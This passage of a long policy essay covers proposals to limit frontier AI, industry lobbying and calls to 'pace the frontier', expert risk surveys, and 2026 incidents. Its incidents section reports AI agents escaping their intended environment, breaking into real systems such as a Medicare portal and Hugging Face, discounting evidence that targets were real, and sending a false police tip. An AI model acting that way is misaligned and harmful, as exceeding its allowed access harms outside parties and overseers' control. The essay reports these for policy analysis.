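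Verification would be harder than for the test ban, which needed no inspectors. Satellites can probably find a very large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. That would take inspectors or monitoring devices. Belfield describes a less intrusive method, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with undeclared training, but the auditor learns nothing else about its work. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware changes in their plan are not ready for use.

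A government would also want to know when the limit would end. Finke surveyed eight earlier agreements, including the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none stated conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. Their exit terms mainly covered how a single country could leave. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

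A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. Finke also warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the time preparing to expand. Five years is also a long time for a limit that becomes less effective every year, so members would need a way to tighten it before it expires.

Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly as long as the quickest construction of a frontier data centre. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of controversial withdrawals such as those of the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and North Korea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Leaving it out would make the agreement more durable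 but harder to get through the US Senate, as the White House recognised with the test ban.

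## 2023 to 2026: AI companies that ask to be regulated

Several frontier AI developers have been asking governments for rules since 2023, even though a limit on frontier AI would cost them a great deal. They may fear what they are building, but a dominant company can also gain from regulation, so its support alone doesn't show that a rule is necessary or well designed.

### What a dominant company can gain from rules

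Many safety rules impose fixed costs. A company has to hire evaluators, write reports and secure its computers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If this costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 20 percent for one with sales of $50 million. The large company might support the rule just because it keeps the small one out. The $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 reduces this effect, because the same cost would be at most 2 percent of revenue for any company above it.

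Keeping out new competitors is only one possible motive, and each motive predicts support for different rules:

| Motive | Rules the company would support |
|---|---|
| Bind rivals | Limits that apply to all competitors at once, foreign ones included, and cost them more than they cost the company |
| Raise the cost of entry | Licences, fixed reporting duties and a low size threshold |
| Replace a patchwork of state laws | A federal law that overrides state laws, even if it is weak |
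| Limit liability | Rules that protect a company from lawsuits if it complies |
| Reduce a danger it fears | Limits on its own most valuable work, with outside inspection and real penalties |

Some of these predictions overlap. A company that fears a catastrophe would also want regulation to bind its rivals, since if it stopped alone, it might only lose customers to them. A company's positions on state laws and liability are better tests, because fear of a catastrophe gives it no reason to seek protection from lawsuits or stricter state laws.

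### From the Senate hearings to SB 53

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In July Dario Amodei, who heads its competitor Anthropic, recommended a system of testing and auditing to senators. But *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to lighten the company's duties under the draft AI Act.

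The companies disagreed more openly once states began writing laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, while Anthropic, after winning amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a federal framework that would override state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed a later attempt by some members of Congress to block state rules without passing any federal ones. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

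OpenAI supported regulation in general but resisted several specific laws. Anthropic more often supported such laws, though usually after they had become milder.

### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more in the second quarter than Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. AI companies' lobbying spending jumped in the third quarter as regulation began to look more likely, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent the most of any large technology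 company that quarter. Meta also took back part of its fund for the midterm elections, according to Anastasakos's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2026 | Election money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million, first half | $1 million from Amodei to Public First |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million, first half | Large gifts from its president, Greg Brockman, to Leading the Future |
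| Google | About $6.5 million, first half | |
| Microsoft | About $5 million, first half | |
| Meta | $5.9 million, third quarter | $65 million fund, of which it took back $25 million |

The lobbying totals don't show which way a company pushed. The election money is easier to interpret because most of it went through two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, but on condition that none of it goes to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the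 Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. They spent the most on a June Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their spending on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

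Most of the Republicans either network supported in November's closest races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The letter and the September call

In June 2026 Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* to introduce a legislative proposal from Anthropic. The proposal would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on risks at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

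The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. It had 1,134 signers that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signers asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In a similarly conditional statement, OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee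 Open Letter*).

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies to slow down now. Amodei gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a more capable version of the agents in OpenAI's incident could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
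2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might stand in the way.
3. Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, endorsed the essay within an hour. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, followed, though Hassabis added that the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, dared the companies to slow down voluntarily. Sacks wrote that if they did not, the call was either an election stunt or another attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the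 rules to their own advantage.

Neither Trump nor Congress hurried to respond, as ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House, but it was voluntary.

### November's warnings and proposals

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problem could be fixed. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might hold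 back even if doing so hurt the company.

The sources were anonymous, and employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But Amodei confirmed part of the account six days later by disclosing that Anthropic had pushed back its releases and delayed training its next model.

The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader control over the pace of development. The speed limit would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. He still opposed a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not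 get ahead and that careful developers can make AI safe.

Altman and Brockman published a shorter memo on the same day. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies could pass these limits only after proving that their safeguards work. According to Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), Amodei worries most about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry most about how much smarter than people it becomes.

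Each plan would suit its sponsor in one respect. A cap on capability would first stop whichever company is ahead, while a waiting period for every company would probably leave the leaders in the same order. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says Anthropic was winning the commercial race in September. This is only weak evidence that each company wants to restrict the other, since each plan would also restrict its own sponsor.

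### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture because large laboratories could absorb its fixed costs, while companies making small custom models could not. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had written a draft bill and that Sacks had made a similar complaint about it in October. The draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI, and Sacks said this threshold would eventually cover many startups.

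The charge is most plausible on this point. The draft's threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and companies' computing budgets keep growing. But the European Union already uses the same threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. In June Anthropic had proposed reviewing its criteria every year and eventually basing them on what models can do. Exempting companies below a minimum revenue, as California does, would answer much of Sacks's objection, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

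Amodei's positions on state laws and liability count against the charge. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic could save money if Congress did the opposite in both cases. But Anthropic gives up little by taking these positions before there is a bill to negotiate, and it could still trade them away.

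OpenAI's record fits better with wanting a single national rulebook. The company asked for one in 2025, and Brockman, who co-wrote the November memo on limits, is among the largest donors to a network that campaigns for one. Brockman donated personally, and a national rulebook could in principle include strict limits. But the network wants light regulation, which makes it an odd choice for a donor who wants strict limits soon.

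If Anthropic fears a catastrophe, it should make some sacrifices before the law requires them, and it has made a few. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also adopted its own waiting period, though of only 14 days.

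Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate. Häggström supposes that once AI starts improving itself in earnest, it would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach a critical level. Over six generations, Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add at most 84 days, and the 60-to-90-day wait proposed to Congress would add at most 12 to 18 months. The real delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Only the wait proposed to Congress might come close to that.

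The gap between 14 days and 60 shows how little the public can expect from voluntary action, even by the company that has argued hardest for slowing down. It does not prove bad faith, because a company that feared both the technology and its competitors would also do little alone and ask for a law that bound everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position this way in July.

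### How far the comparison with DuPont holds

DuPont's support for the ozone treaty is the usual precedent for a large company helping to restrict its own product. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, so its withdrawal removed a large part of the supply. No AI company is in that position. If Anthropic stopped selling frontier models, its customers could switch to OpenAI or Google, which would then have more money for development.

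DuPont could also expect to sell substitutes to the same customers at higher prices. AI companies have no comparable product to sell in place of stronger models. Anthropic might gain a smaller advantage, because a law would make rivals pay for safety work that it already funds and they could otherwise skip. Amodei describes competition on safety as a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and so spread to other companies, and a law would spread them faster. But Anthropic's advantage is worth far less than the business that a strict limit would threaten.

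Fear of foreign competitors is stronger in AI than it was in the CFC industry, and it has pushed companies in a different direction. DuPont wanted a treaty that would bind its European rivals, whereas Amodei would slow American development only as much as the American lead over China allows. If each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length, the seven-month lead that Finke estimates would be gone by the third or fourth model. The plan therefore depends on slowing Chinese developers as well, and Amodei supports tighter chip export controls for this purpose. Berkowitz found no similar change of position among Chinese companies. Europe's CFC producers were reluctant too, but their governments were already negotiating a treaty with the United States when DuPont changed its position.

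The AI industry is also split, partly over open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a company that publishes them lets anyone run and modify the model. The company then can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or make anybody wait 60 days before using it to build another. Rules like Amodei's would be harder on companies that publish weights than on those that sell access to a model they control. Many Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish weights, so much of the supply would continue despite an American ban.

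Just before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief (2026). Anthropic did not sign. It said it had never advocated banning open-weight models, but warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

When an industry is divided, legislators can find allies in it, as they did with CFCs. But DuPont's competitors could follow it in switching to substitutes, while a company whose business depends on open weights has no similar alternative. Such a company is more like the Californian growers who relied on methyl bromide and delayed its phase-out for years.

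Like DuPont in 1986, AI companies had some reason in September to expect regulation whatever they did. Members of Congress were asking for action before the midterms, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly supporting safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. But Congress had passed nothing by early December. If the threat of regulation fades, the companies will have less reason to keep supporting strict rules.

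### Whether to discount the companies' support

Critics on the left and the right agree that AI companies should not design their own regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants government rules but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI write them. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business does not need to capture rules it created. Karpf points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown while preparing to sell its shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic went public in November. Its shares rose about 8 percent on the morning Amodei published the second essay, so investors apparently did not expect the plan to cost much, though other news may have moved the price.

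A company can also promise restraint but decide for itself when the promise applies. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. DuPont's 1975 pledge on CFCs had the same weakness. Embedded evaluators would help only if somebody could act on what they found. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model have influence because the government can impose serious penalties.

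Supporters can reply that a good rule works whatever the motives behind it. DuPont expected to profit from the end of CFCs, and the ozone layer is still recovering. Corporate support also weakens the argument that rules are impractical, as DuPont's 1986 forecast about substitutes did. Now that Anthropic has evaluators working inside the company, its competitors will find it harder to tell Congress that such access is unworkable. Critics can also hold companies to their public commitments, as Sacks did when he dared them to slow down first.

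The critics' evidence is mostly a reason to be careful about details, such as who falls under a rule and who enforces it, where a company's interests can do the most harm. It is a poor reason to reject testing or a waiting period altogether. Anthropic's June proposal, for example, included a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not simply hire the most lenient one.

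## 2017 to 2026: expert agreement and alarming incidents in AI

AI companies have a stake in how governments regulate them, so legislators also need to know whether scientists agree about the danger. Since 2017, AI researchers have tried several times to show that they agree, at first by copying the geneticists who met at Asilomar in 1975.

### Principles, a pause letter and a statement on extinction

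In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs and scholars to the same conference centre in California. They produced 23 voluntary principles in two and a half days. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that thousands of people and organisations later signed them.

The AI principles gave laboratories nothing definite to comply with. They called for "constructive and healthy" exchanges between researchers and policymakers, and Blue and Hogan ask what would make an exchange healthy. The geneticists, by contrast, had specified the type of laboratory needed for each type of experiment, including details such as air locks.

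The geneticists had also paused their work first, in 1974, and used the time to meet and write rules. AI researchers wrote principles first and asked for a pause six years later, when companies were already competing. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause training of more powerful systems for six months so that experts could develop safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. Development seemed to speed up instead, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded an AI company.

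The difference is partly due to who employed the scientists. Most scientists working on recombinant DNA were at universities, and many depended on a government funder that could impose conditions. Most AI developers work for private companies, so a researcher who signed the 2023 letter usually had no power to carry out what it asked for.

Later in 2023, hundreds of prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, cites the statement as evidence of broad consensus. But the statement proposed no specific action, which made it easy to sign and gave governments no policy to accept or refuse.

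More recent appeals have come from inside the companies. In the July 2026 letter, employees asked for tools to slow AI development. In September, several researchers endorsed a warning that AI could be catastrophic if it surpassed human abilities. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, said the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams.

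### What AI researchers say in surveys

People who sign a letter already agree with it, so surveys are a better guide to the whole field. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

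The result depends heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard about the danger, and their median answer beforehand was between 40 and 60 percent.

University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that existential risk accounted for only 3.4 percent of the 3,718 responses. Malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent) came up more often. Another 4 percent named the alignment or control of AI, and 1 percent the loss of human agency or meaning.

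These results are compatible with the 2023 survey. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The surveys suggest that most AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously enough to assign it a probability, but few consider it their main concern.

The most detailed recent estimates come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI advances slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses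 the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Karanam | 3,718 responses from AI researchers | Greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

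Researchers may agree on policy without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That majority is well short of the near-unanimous vote at Asilomar in 1975.

### The sceptics' case

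Some sceptics doubt that the probabilities mean anything. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* calls the 2023 survey speculative and suggests that it was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that researchers answered four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction, with a median of 5 percent on three and 10 percent on the other. The result therefore didn't come from one odd question, but researchers may still not know how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

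Others think AI is dangerous mainly because of the people who use it. One respondent to the London survey worried about people using much "stupider" AI for their own benefit at others' expense, not about a superintelligent machine going rogue. Karanam finds that researchers tended to see AI as a normal technology. Someone with this view would regulate fraud, surveillance or unsafe medical software, and would think a limit on training addresses the wrong problem.

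Blue and Hogan argue that Asilomar-style meetings let the people who build a technology decide which risks count, while the public waits to hear the result. In their view, the 2017 principles promoted longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people in the distant future, and strengthened the industry's control over its own regulation. Tech Brew (2025) quotes a related complaint from the organisers of a survey of AI researchers, that the field's range of views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". These are good reasons to involve more people in the decision, but they are little evidence of how large the danger is, because a self-serving warning can still be correct.

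Some forecasters on the 2026 panel were more hopeful because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

### Why ozone scientists could agree more easily

Ozone scientists also disagreed for years, but only about numbers within a shared theory. They knew how chlorine destroys ozone, and they could measure both gases in the air. By 1986 they could tell governments roughly how far CFC production had to fall to stop chlorine from building up.

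Testers can measure what an AI model is able to do, such as finding software flaws, but no instrument measures how close it is to escaping human control. Estimating the chance of catastrophe from these tests requires further assumptions about competition between companies, future designs and how people would respond, so personal estimates vary widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher who puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, and an OpenAI employee who reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years unless governments regulate or developers slow down together.

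Asking AI models doesn't help either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the question from the 2023 survey, but their answers probably reflect published polls of experts and the choices developers made in training.

AI has a joint scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 2025 edition sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as many banks and hospitals depending on the same few AI providers. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose the wrong rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for more evidence.

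That is a fair description of the problem, but it gives negotiators much less to work with than the ozone assessments did. Ozone negotiators could turn a projected concentration of chlorine into a production limit, whereas AI scientists have no agreed way to turn a list of risks into a limit on training. Governments also don't share a view of the evidence. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, describes allies and rivals as disagreeing over basic facts. The political scientist Peter Haas credited an epistemic community, a network of experts with a shared understanding of a problem, with bringing governments together on ozone. AI researchers have a similar network, but they don't yet have a similar shared understanding to pass on to governments.

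### The incidents of 2026

The ozone hole persuaded governments partly because anyone could picture it on a map. Scientists identified a likely cause and confirmed it within about three years. Companies expected to have CFC substitutes within a few years, which offered a remedy. The hole also returned every spring, which kept attention on it.

The AI incidents of 2026 involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI agents also escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a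 site where developers share AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN and The Indian Express in August and September.

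In October Anthropic added that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police complained that the company took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

These incidents closely match one part of the description of a useful focusing event, because they were small harms that made a larger one easier to believe. After four leading developers confirmed break-ins to real systems in 2026, a sceptic could no longer truthfully say that AI systems broke out of their limits only in artificial experiments.

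In other ways the incidents were weaker warnings than the ozone hole. The public could see little of them and often heard about them from the company responsible, weeks or months later. The cause was also open to interpretation. Anthropic's account includes both a configuration error, which points to careless testing, and a model that ignored evidence that its target was real, which points to a problem in the model itself.

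The remedies were easy to find but narrow. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which should prevent a repeat of the accident but does much less to guard against a future model that is harder to contain. Limiting CFCs, by contrast, addressed both the ozone hole that people could see and the worldwide ozone loss that scientists feared.

### How governments responded

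The American inquiry used a law written for other purposes. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), its investigation into possible consumer protection violations had begun in the summer. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Its power over unfair or deceptive practices lets it investigate whether a company misled customers about safety, but it has no general power to decide how capable a model may be.

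Even so, the FTC inquiry may change companies' behaviour. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Information Age reported that the Australian government was planning tighter control of AI.

The Trump administration has mostly resisted binding rules. When companies called for a slowdown in September, the Treasury replied that the United States could not pause because China would not. The government had already imposed one restriction on 12 June, suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That order limited who could use the models after release but did not restrict what companies could build. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50 percent chance that the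 United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

### Public concern and votes

Most Americans are worried about AI and want rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Respondents favored requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, by 86 percent to 9. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

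The incidents may have done little to change these opinions. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers were almost the same. More people worried about humans using AI to cause harm (52 percent) than about AI agents causing harm on their own (33 percent).

It is harder to say whether this concern can decide an election. In an October Associated Press poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but few thought either party had an advantage in dealing with it (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have no reason to switch over it. The poll also found people about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control, so a candidate could win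 worried voters by talking about jobs without mentioning limits on frontier models.

A partisan gap is also appearing. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap could make AI a more useful campaign issue for Democrats, but it would also make a treaty harder to ratify, since that takes Senate votes from both parties.

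Public opinion in late 2026 probably makes it politically safe to support AI rules, but there is less evidence that voters punish politicians who do nothing. In the New York primary where AI groups spent the most, the winner and the main losing candidate had both campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show what happens to a candidate who opposes AI safety measures.

### Whether global rules need a crisis

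Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026, before most of these incidents, that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They write that the United States and China both put national advantage first and that better summits will not change that. They think a crisis could, because it would shorten the time for decisions and weaken those who would block them. Many experts share this expectation. In Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, more than 70 percent of the 350 foreign policy experts named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change.

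The paper's main evidence comes from three crises: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry computer attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. From them it draws four factors that decide whether a crisis produces lasting rules:

- Leaders describe the event as a shared threat, not an isolated failure.
- Somebody has recognised authority to act quickly.
- Institutions that can carry out decisions already exist.
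- The main countries and companies gain enough from the new rules to keep them.

The financial crisis met these conditions best. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, regulators understood how the losses spread, and central banks and the G20 could act immediately. WannaCry is closer to the AI incidents. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. But Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and one researcher stopped the attack by buying a web address. Governments responded by strengthening their cybersecurity agencies and clarifying some norms, which was a much milder response than the banking rules that followed the financial crisis.

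The AI incidents of 2026 meet few of these conditions. They harmed particular companies and agencies, not all the major powers at once. No international body has authority over frontier AI, and the United States and China continued to compete. The response was therefore largely what one would expect from the paper's argument. But this is a weak test of that argument, because its supporters could say that any incident that didn't lead to rules was too small.

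All three of the paper's main cases also began with a crisis, so they can't show that rules fail without one. The Biological Weapons Convention is a counterexample, since governments agreed on a worldwide ban in 1972 without a biological disaster. They could do so because the ban required the United States to give up almost nothing more and had no inspectors. The claim that rules need a crisis is more convincing for an agreement that would require large sacrifices and close checking, as a limit on frontier AI would.

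### Whether action after a crisis would still be early

Rules adopted after an AI failure at several banks would come too late to protect the banks' customers but would still come before a catastrophe affecting everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks a warning like this is fairly likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid.

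These figures do not show which event would come first. Wilkinson and colleagues list loss of control over an AI system among the possible crises. If people could not regain control, they would have no later chance to write rules. Waiting for a crisis is reasonable only for dangers that build up through smaller failures.

A limit on AI could also be out of date by the time it took effect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after British scientists reported the ozone hole, and the American banking law came almost two years after the worst of the financial crisis. If the computation needed for a given AI ability halves every year, a computing limit based on the models involved in a crisis would be about five times too high 28 months later.

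Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and developing ways to shut down a model quickly. *The Option Space*, which examines health, nuclear and environmental disasters, also finds that international action depends on conditions in place before the disaster. In December 2026, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, while accepting that this would need both the United States and China.

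## 2018 to 2026: AI treated as a matter of national security

Leaders can act before an accident happens if they can persuade people that a technology threatens the country's survival. This process is called securitization, and the main book on it is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

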